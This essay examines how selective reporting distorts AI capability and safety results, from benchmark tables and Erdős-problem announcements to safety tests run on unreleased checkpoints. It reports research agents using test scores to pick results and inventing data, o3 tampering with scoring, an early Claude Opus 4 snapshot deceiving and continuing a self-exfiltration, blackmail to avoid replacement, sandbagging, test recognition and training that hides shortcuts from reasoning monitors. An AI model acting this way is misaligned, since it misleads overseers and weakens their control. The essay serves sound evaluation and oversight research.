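When a lab copies a competitor's score, the score usually comes from the competitor's own report, which had every reason to be favorable. If both developers chose favorable settings, the two biases may partly cancel out, but the settings may differ so much that the comparison means little. Rerunning every model with the same setup solves that problem, but it lets the lab choose a setup that suits its own model. Outside testers have less reason to favor one lab over another.

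A lab can also choose the published score for a competitor's model that makes its own model look better. In 2023, a competitor preparing a release table could have cited either Google's own MMLU score for its Gemini model, 71.8%, or the outside researchers' 65.22%, and named its source correctly. If the competitor's own model had scored 68%, citing the lower figure would have placed it above Gemini instead of below.

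Even a fair comparison may not show whether a lead is larger than chance would produce. In Türkoğlu's sample, 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread of results across runs, and none of the 26 from 2024 onward did. This is understandable, because training a large model twice is very expensive, but readers can't tell how much the result depended on luck in training.

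Developers also want to show why their model is better, which requires comparing it with the same model without the new feature. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims about new designs or training methods. For 19 of them, developers had tested the model with and without the change, keeping its size and training data the same. For another 20, the comparison also changed other things, and 34 had no comparison. Developers may have run some of the missing comparisons and left them out because the results were disappointing, but they may equally never have run them.

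### Research software that chooses its own results

AI systems that do research can make the same kind of selection automatically. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

AI researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version on the test set once, at the end. If they look at the test scores while choosing, the winning score is no longer an independent measurement.

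In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), each system first produced 20 research projects. From each project, the researchers took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets, and asked the system to pick one. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked again. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times.

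| How often the system chose | Original scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best candidate in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best candidate in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst candidate | 0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time, evidently because that candidate now had the best test score. In both systems, the part of the software that picks the best experiment used test scores that the designers had given it access to, although nobody had told either system to exaggerate its results.

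The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy benchmarks more often when it could recognize them. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty, under meaningless names. Without further information, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest level, about what chance would produce. When the researchers added the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, the share rose to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets, but in about 80% of its runs it took the first four on the list.

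In some runs, the systems replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and their papers did not always mention it. The researchers had deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so legitimate scores should not have been much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs.

Both systems date from 2025, and Luo and colleagues replaced one of the language models in The AI Scientist v2 because its developer had withdrawn it. Newer systems may behave differently, and designers could prevent this selection by withholding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

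The finished papers gave little sign of the problem. Luo and colleagues had another AI model judge whether projects had selected their results after seeing the test scores, as half of them had. From the paper alone, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 70% when it also had the code and the logs of every experiment, but it still wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects. A lab's release table gives readers even less information than a paper does.

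## Survivorship: abandoned models and unreported failures

Some of a lab's work never appears in a release table. Engineers stop training runs that are going badly, and managers shelve finished models. Models attempt research problems and fail, and staff complete studies that the company does not publish. Most of this work leaves no public trace, although the models that Arena withdrew from its leaderboard left frozen scores.

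Carhart corrected the average for mutual funds by including closed funds. Readers of AI results usually can't add the missing cases, but they can ask which ones would change the answer to their question.

### What each question needs

A correct proof or counterexample found by a model remains valid no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the best results of this kind as an existence proof that AI can contribute to mathematical research, but notes that it is hard to tell how common they are.

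Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving any one problem, and a lab gives it 500. If the chances are independent, the probability that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.995^500, or 92%. The lab will very likely have a discovery to announce, even though the model fails 199 times in 200 on average. To work out the success rate, a reader needs to know how many problems the lab tried.

| Question | What a reader has to count |
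|---|---|
| Is this conjecture true? | Nothing beyond one correct proof or counterexample |
| What share of such problems can the model solve? | Every problem the lab gave it |
| How reliably does it solve one particular problem? | Every attempt at that problem |
| What does a solution cost? | The spending on all attempts, including failures |
| How good are the lab's training methods? | Every training run, including those it stopped |
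| What has the lab learned about AI's effects? | Every study it carried out, including unpublished ones |

Even if the records of stopped training runs were public, readers would need to interpret them carefully. A run abandoned at a low point might have recovered, so treating its last score as final could make the lab's methods look worse than they are. Linnainmaa described the same error in judging the managers of closed funds.

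### Discoveries announced one at a time

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

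OpenAI ran the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't state how many. After checking the proof for one of them, the unit distance problem, it measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computation. OpenAI picked this problem because a model had already solved it, so the results show how reliable the models are on it but can't be extended to the rest of the collection.

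In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions this counterexample and calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The paper builds on *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts, the human help and the computing costs often go undisclosed.

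A published cost estimate can leave out failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charges for its Sol model. It gave no figure for the problems on which Astra made no progress.

### Passes over the Erdős problems

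Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, has a website that lists the hundreds of open problems Erdős left. Several groups have used the list to count failures as well as successes.

Early in 2026, a database of AI attempts showed success rates of 1 to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao estimated that 1 to 2% of the open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with little human help. His estimate is a different quantity from a success rate, because a model that could solve 2% of the problems, but only on one attempt in ten, would succeed in 0.2% of its attempts.

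Another group used AI to screen 700 conjectures that the site listed as open, and reported 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions the AI found in existing literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were really open. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for formal proofs, settled 9 of 353 statements. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine came from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven.

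For their own benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures in advance from 652 open problems, choosing the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős first considered in 1931, but that attempt cost $405. The attempt could exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the software was using Sol's lower ones. Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the score.

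Solving 3% of the hardest problems is much more impressive than the 1 to 2% from the start of the year, because the earlier attempts included many obscure problems that turned out to be easy. The list of open problems also has a survivorship effect. Models tend to solve the easy problems first, and solved problems leave the list, so the success rate on the rest can fall while the models improve.

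### What the failures cost

At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, resolving a conjecture costs about $10,000 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five resolved conjectures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

The listed costs of the 14 successful attempts, some of which solved the same conjecture again, add up to about $4,600, or 2% of the total. A reader who saw only the successes would conclude that a solution costs around $330. If the same proportion applied to OpenAI's ten results from August, the full cost would have been nearly $100,000 instead of $2,000. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's problems and methods were different.

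Repeating an attempt helped on only a few problems. Of the five conjectures Astra resolved, it resolved two on every attempt, one in 2 of 4 attempts, and two in 1 of 3 attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the others. Even the one-in-three rates probably overstate Astra's chance of success on those conjectures, because a conjecture is counted among the five only if at least one attempt succeeded.

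Some researchers deliberately average the cost over successful attempts, following a convention from AlphaProof Nexus. The paper *h1* (2026) does this for a theorem-proving system. On one Erdős problem, all 16 of the system's runs ended in software errors, so the cost by this measure is undefined. The cost figures therefore omit the problem on which the system did worst, although its success rate counts the errors as failures.

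AI appears much more successful in the published literature than on the fixed lists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 (about 14%) were still open, and another 93 were partly resolved. By contrast, Astra left 97% of the conjectures on Bloom's list open in its single attempts. Mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem on which they and the AI made no progress. This selection can't explain the whole gap, though, because human authors contributed to many of the papers and Bloom's problems are unusually hard.

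### How the choice of problems changes the success rate

Complete reporting makes a success rate accurate for the problems tested, but the rate can be very different for other problems. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the first ten with a model it was still training. It published an attempt at every problem and judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, after withdrawing an earlier claim about a sixth.

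The ten attempts OpenAI published had been through some selection. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that some were the best of several, chosen by people. The model was also changing from day to day. It solved two problems at first, then a third, and another two days after that. The score of five out of ten therefore reflects several checkpoints and human selection, rather than one model working alone.

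The organizers ran the next round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems, with no human help after the start. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed. The best single system solved six or seven, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so counting all four systems together added at most one solved problem.

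Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. One of the university systems, *ProofCouncil* (2026), cost about $213 per attempted problem, including failures, in its developers' tests.

Before choosing the ten problems, the organizers tested the candidates on several AI models and dropped two that turned out to follow from published work. None of these models had solved any of the ten that remained. A typical problem from a mathematician's notes might therefore be easier than these ten, and models might solve such problems more often.

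*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, requested from experts, and did not remove problems that AI could solve. Each calculation would typically take a specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 under both conditions. Each agent made only one attempt per problem under each condition. With web access, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem, including failures.

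Astra at first seemed to get several more wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of those cases. Checking only the disagreements would miss any case where Astra and an expert gave the same wrong answer, but two mistaken calculations would rarely give the same number.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) falls between these tests. It contains 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences. Four evaluators judged whether each answer solved its problem, and on average they accepted 14% of Astra's answers.

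| Test | Task | Best single system |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and Bloom | Settle an especially hard open conjecture with a formal proof | 2 of 68 (Astra) |
| *OpenProblemBench* | Solve an open problem to the satisfaction of evaluators | 14% of 82 (Astra) |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Prove a result that its contributor has proved but not published | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Chandra and colleagues | Calculate an unpublished answer that an expert knows | 49 of 50 (Astra) |

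In these tests Astra's success rate ranges from 3% to 98%, and both figures include every failure. A company could truthfully advertise either one. Neither measures how often Astra can solve a physics problem that nobody has solved before. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors to keep important open problems out of the set, and they stress that choosing a good question and turning it into a calculation are separate skills.

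### The 4,000 problems

In October, OpenAI released results from a newer internal model, along with the number of problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this may not be the model's success rate, because a group is not necessarily one solved problem. Some papers report progress on a problem without solving it, and a group may hold several papers. The percentage also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. Still, it is low enough to rule out some readings of the release, such as that the model solves most of the open problems it attempts.

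OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This average also covers only the results. Readers would need to know how long the model worked on the other problems to calculate the computation per result with failures included.

### Shelved models and unpublished studies

Labs seldom document the models they abandon or postpone. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a partial exception. In April 2025, Meta published benchmark scores on which Behemoth beat several competitors while the model was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The scores stayed public, but outsiders could not test the model.

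Companies also decide which of their researchers' studies to publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or that showed its Gemini model performing worse than others. DeepMind said it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

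Outsiders will underestimate what a company can do if it withholds a paper describing a useful technique, and overestimate its model if it withholds one reporting an unfavorable comparison.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

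These accounts rely largely on unnamed employees, and neither establishes how many studies went unpublished or what those studies found. Each of OpenAI's published studies may be sound, but readers would need a list of the studies it held back to know what its economists have found overall. The section on safety results covers unpublished safety findings.

In mathematics, outside pressure has made OpenAI's releases more complete. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group that OpenAI consults, asked mathematicians how labs should release results and received over 600 replies. The survey used the example of OpenAI announcing that it had many results without giving details. A week after the group published its recommendations, OpenAI released the papers, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

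### Models stronger than the public ones

Survivorship usually makes a record look too good, but the public record can also understate a lab's capabilities. The unit distance result OpenAI announced came from an internal model, and the ten August results came from Astra about a month before customers could use it. By then OpenAI was already working on a stronger model. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, that it had begun training the new model on August 28, six days before it released Astra, and that the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

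Astra's result of 2 out of 68 was already a badly outdated measure of OpenAI's abilities in September, the same month Adamczewski and Bloom published it. OpenAI is not the only lab in this position, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also credits an unreleased research version of Claude with a mathematical advance.

A lab's published successes can thus exaggerate how often its models succeed, even while its best internal model is better than anything the public has seen. Which error matters more depends on the reader. A customer choosing a product needs to know the released model's success rate, counting its failures. A government trying to anticipate what AI will soon be able to do needs to know about the lab's best internal model. Governments currently learn about such models mainly from the successes that labs choose to announce.

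AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI declined, saying it needs such tests to develop better tools for science. If labs agreed but kept building models in private, fewer discoveries would come from systems that outsiders can't examine, but outsiders would also know less about how capable those systems are.

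## Safety results and the checkpoint they describe

A lab that announces a mathematical discovery is claiming that its model can do something. Many safety results support the opposite kind of claim, such as that a model cannot help someone build a weapon or rarely deceives people. Choosing among results can distort these claims too, but a choice that exaggerates one claim may be a sensible precaution for another.

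### Which way the error runs

Suppose a lab tests ten checkpoints on a set of virology questions and publishes the highest score. That score will be somewhat too high on average, because the lab picked the best of several results. Virologists who buy the model will expect too much of it. If the lab uses the score to decide whether the model needs stricter safeguards, the same error makes the lab more likely to add them, and at worst it adds a safeguard that nobody needed.

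When a test measures misbehavior, the lowest result makes a model look best. In an invented example, a lab runs 400 test conversations with each of ten checkpoints, all of which have a true deception rate of 5%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten measured rates will be around 3.3%. An error of 1.7 points would hardly matter in a capability score of 70%, but here it understates the rate of deception by a third.

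| Claim | Choice that flatters the claim | More cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at a task | The highest score of several checkpoints | The average score of the released checkpoint |
| The model cannot do something dangerous | A low score from a weak checkpoint or a half-hearted test | The highest score of any checkpoint, with the best available prompts and tools |
| The model rarely misbehaves | The lowest rate of several checkpoints | The released checkpoint's rate on new scenarios |
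| The model often misbehaves | The highest rate of several scenarios | The rate across all the scenarios tried |

The last row applies when researchers try many scenarios until a model does something alarming. Their result proves that the behavior is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

### A clean record

No failures at all is the most reassuring result a safety test can produce. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and a lab runs 300 independent trials. The lab should expect about three failures, but the probability of seeing none is

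0.99^300 = 0.049

or about 5%. Now suppose the lab tests ten independent checkpoints that all have the same 1% rate. The probability that at least one of them gets through its 300 trials without a failure is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^10 = 0.395

or about 40%. If the lab releases that checkpoint and publishes its record, the record will be accurate, and the model will be no safer than the other nine.

If a single checkpoint shows no failures in 300 trials, a reader can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. If the checkpoint was the cleanest of ten, the same evidence only supports a limit of about 1.7%. Bringing the limit back to 1% would take about 525 trials per checkpoint, enough to cut the chance that a checkpoint with a 1% failure rate shows no failures from 5% to about 0.5%. Running 300 new trials on the chosen checkpoint alone would take fewer trials. If its true failure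 rate is 1%, they will reveal at least one failure 95% of the time.

The 40% figure depends on the checkpoints being independent. If the lab tests them all on the same 300 prompts, and the same few prompts are hard for every checkpoint, the checkpoints will tend to pass or fail together. The chance of finding a clean one is then closer to 5%.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. But on one task, which asked the model to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. A tester who happened to leave out tasks like that one could have run far more than 300 trials and seen much less cheating.

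### Results from an earlier version

A lab can also publish safety results for a checkpoint it never releases. OpenAI did this with o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a blog post from the same month, quotes an OpenAI employee known online as Roon. Roon wrote that OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on "an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released model was better.

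Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose this checkpoint for its low scores. Roon blamed the pace of progress, which meant staff had to write more system cards, and said the tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous rather than show off their abilities. But the tests are less useful for that purpose if they cover only a weaker version of the model. According to the blog post, deciding that a model is safe requires an upper bound on its abilities, and OpenAI describes the results in its system card as a lower bound.

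The card rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. The post suggests that a better test might have raised another rating to medium, though probably not to high.

The earlier checkpoint may also have made o1 look less safe in one respect. That checkpoint did substantially worse than o1-preview, the previous version, on StrongReject, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Later training may have fixed this, but the published scores do not show whether the released model did better or worse than the checkpoint, or by how much.

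OpenAI described a more thorough process in the o3 card. It tested intermediate checkpoints throughout training and reran its automated tests on the versions it was about to launch. Outside testers as a group received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR spent its 15 days testing earlier checkpoints. In another exercise, outside testers compared different models' answers in conversations that included images. OpenAI gave them several checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini during the exercise and combined each model's results under a single name. Combined results can hide differences between checkpoints, including any change for the worse just before release.

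### How hard the testers try

A test of the right checkpoint can still make a dangerous model look harmless if the elicitation is weak. When METR tested o1, it estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model did not use the supplied tools correctly. If a model solved 40% of a set of tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, turning all of those failures into successes with better tools would raise its score to 82%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some of those attempts would still fail for other reasons.

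The version of the model matters as much as the tools. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the median expert scored 42%. Of the several versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI tested, only a helpful-only version of o3, trained without the usual refusals and able to browse the web, scored higher. If OpenAI had tested only the launch candidates, it could have reported that its new models did worse than a typical expert.

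Removing refusals from a model does not always work completely. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in its tests of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. On a test that asked for detailed instructions for making influenza, the helpful-only version planned to give less detailed answers in about 2% of the transcripts that showed its reasoning. An effect that small would barely change the score, but Anthropic could find it only because the model had written down its plan.

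A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can make a much larger difference. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one test of AI research. A lab that tried only its standard scaffold would have reported less than half the performance its model could reach on that test.

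Outside testers often have less time to find such improvements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would reduce both overestimates and underestimates of a model's abilities, because testers could fix faulty tests and rerun surprising ones. Rushed testers, though, are more likely to miss an ability the model has than to report one it lacks.

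### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage, and published Apollo's findings in the model's system card. Apollo reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malicious software or forge legal documents, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

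Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. It attributed most of this behavior to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation, a flaw it had not yet fixed when Apollo did its work. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which would bring out this flaw. Anthropic then continued training the model. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, it believed the final model behaved about as well in them as other models on the market.

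Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The card's independent measurement therefore covers a version that customers never got, and the evidence on the released model is mainly Anthropic's own assessment. That assessment may well be right, because the early snapshots differed from the final model by more than luck is likely to explain. They were less coherent in general, and some claimed goals as extreme as ending human civilization, while the final model typically stated only harmless goals.

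Repeating Apollo's tests would still have been useful, because a fix may work better on the developer's scenarios than on an outsider's. Engineers who know which scenarios a model has failed can keep adjusting it until it passes them, much as they can adjust a prompt to suit a benchmark's questions. Apollo could have tested the final model on scenarios that Anthropic's engineers had not seen.

Anthropic's account also shows that late changes do not always succeed. When a scenario led the model to believe it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and reported that the behavior was still largely present in the released model.

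### The highest score of any snapshot

Anthropic tests several snapshots of each major model for dangerous capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it tested multiple ordinary snapshots, multiple helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in the assessment it used for its safety decision. For many of these tests, the model's system card gives the score of whichever snapshot did best.

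This produces a composite that may be more capable than any single snapshot. For ordinary capabilities, Anthropic instead averaged most results over five runs at maximum effort. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the model scored 59.5% this way, the figure in the main table. Anthropic reports in a footnote that the model scored 62.7% at high effort, a setting below maximum.

The highest scores are harder to use for other purposes, such as tracking dangerous capabilities over time. If Anthropic tested five snapshots of one model and ten of the next, the second model's best score would tend to be higher even if nothing had improved. In describing its process, Anthropic says only that it tested "multiple" snapshots, so readers cannot tell how much of an increase comes from selection.

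Pooling snapshots can also weaken a reassuring result. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from several versions of the model, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final snapshot, and it deliberately underperformed in 1% of its tests, there would be about an 8% chance that the sample included none of those cases. If all 1,000 came from the final snapshot, that chance would be almost zero.

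A cautious score also has little effect if the lab bases its decision on other grounds. Anthropic could use benchmarks to rule out the next level of autonomous research ability only if a model scored below certain limits, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, although some thought it might be close with powerful enough tools.

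Anthropic had designed the benchmarks to clear models that were obviously not capable enough, so a high score would always require more evidence. But a lab can keep looking for evidence until it finds some that is reassuring. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty over biology with Opus 4, and it released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

Mowshowitz (2026) made the same complaint about Anthropic's newest models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published on the same blog as the o1 critique. He called such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually led to good decisions. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what score would have crossed it, and he disagreed with Anthropic's decision on one of the autonomy thresholds. A lab that does not decide in advance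 which result would change its decision can interpret almost any score as acceptable.

### From the tested model to the one people use

Even when a lab tests the checkpoint it intends to release, customers have to take its word that they are getting that checkpoint. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked whether an outsider could trace an answer from a company's API, the interface software developers use, back to the safety tests of the model that produced it.

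| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a way for customers to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Names the tested snapshot with an identifier that customers can request | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that an answer came from the tested model | 0 |

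OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which dated snapshot produced them. Customers can request a snapshot by date, such as the one from August 7, 2025.

Anthropic is the partial exception in the table. It says it ran the tests for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some of the dangerous-capability results are again the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have no technical way to check which model answers them.

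A model can also change after release while keeping its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Changes to a model's instructions or safety filters may affect its behavior as much as new training does. For example, Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service adds content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model may refuse more requests through Microsoft.

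One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently scored the companies a second time. The paper also gives the number of companies that document changes in a version's behavior as four in one place and three in another. The zero in the last row of the table is more reliable than most of the other counts because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. It means that outsiders could not tell whether a company served the same model it had tested, not that any company served a different one.

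It is technically possible to link a safety result to the checkpoint it describes. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents. Anyone who records the code during a test can later check whether the version on offer is the one they tested.

The documents from autumn 2026 leave similar gaps. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra, and the late changes to Claude Opus 4 show that such a version can differ from the released model in ways that matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes two products that are one model with different safeguards. A test of how much the model knows about biology may apply to both products, but results from a test of how much help a user can get have to specify which product was tested, because Fable's safeguards are stricter.

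### Training a model to look safe

Labs select when they choose between finished checkpoints, and reinforcement learning also selects during training. Over a great many updates, it makes the responses that earned a higher reward more likely, so it favors whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the engineers wanted.

Suppose engineers penalize a model whenever the reasoning it writes before answering mentions an improper shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In this invented example, it takes shortcuts in 40% of its tasks before the training, openly in 30% and silently in 10%. After the training, it takes them openly in 10% and silently in 25%.

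Shortcuts fell only from 40% to 35%, but anyone who counted them by reading the model's reasoning would conclude that they had fallen by two thirds. This could happen whenever training punishes the visible sign of a behavior instead of the behavior itself.

Choosing between checkpoints carries a similar risk if some of them can recognize tests. In a made-up example, checkpoint A misbehaves in 4% of real situations and never recognizes a test, so it also misbehaves in 4% of tests. Checkpoint B misbehaves in 6% of real situations, but it recognizes 70% of tests and never misbehaves in those, so its test rate is 0.3 × 6%, or 1.8%. A lab that picks the checkpoint with the lower test rate will release B, even though B misbehaves more often in real situations.

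Repeating the test does not correct this error. Extra trials remove luck, but checkpoint B would still score 1.8% every time. It would also do about as well on new scenarios that were equally easy to recognize.

Anthropic tries to measure how often its models recognize tests. The blogger cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company uses tools to read a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and that a judge then rates how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2, the rating was high enough to mean that treating the situation as a test had influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

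A high rating does not mean the model behaved better because it recognized the test. It might have behaved the same way for other reasons, or behaved worse if it decided the situation was fictional and nobody could get hurt. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

The 43% can still give a rough idea of how much test recognition could lower a measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a test found misbehavior in 2% of conversations, and the model behaved perfectly in the 43% where it recognized the test. The rate in the other 57% would then be 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. If real use resembled those conversations, the test result would be over 40% too low. This is an illustration, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, and it leaves out weaker forms of recognition that the rating did not cover.

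### Labs that publish bad news

System cards contain quite a lot of unwelcome findings, which suggests that labs don't choose their safety results only to look good. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing the early snapshot of Opus 4. It also reported that the final model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario. The model learned from emails that the engineer was going to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of the runs in which its replacement was more capable and shared its values.

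More recent cards contain less dramatic examples. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions, was "very low" but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. In September, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Abraham and Bucknall also mention that xAI used the Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier safety reporting.

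This is good evidence that labs don't hide everything unfavorable. It is weaker evidence that they publish everything important, because an alarming result also attracts attention and can make a company look honest and its model look powerful. Fortune (2025) covered the blackmail and Apollo's warning, and contrasted Anthropic's full safety report with the late or missing cards for recent Google and OpenAI models. A lab would get less publicity from a dull but important finding, such as a small increase in the rate of misleading answers.

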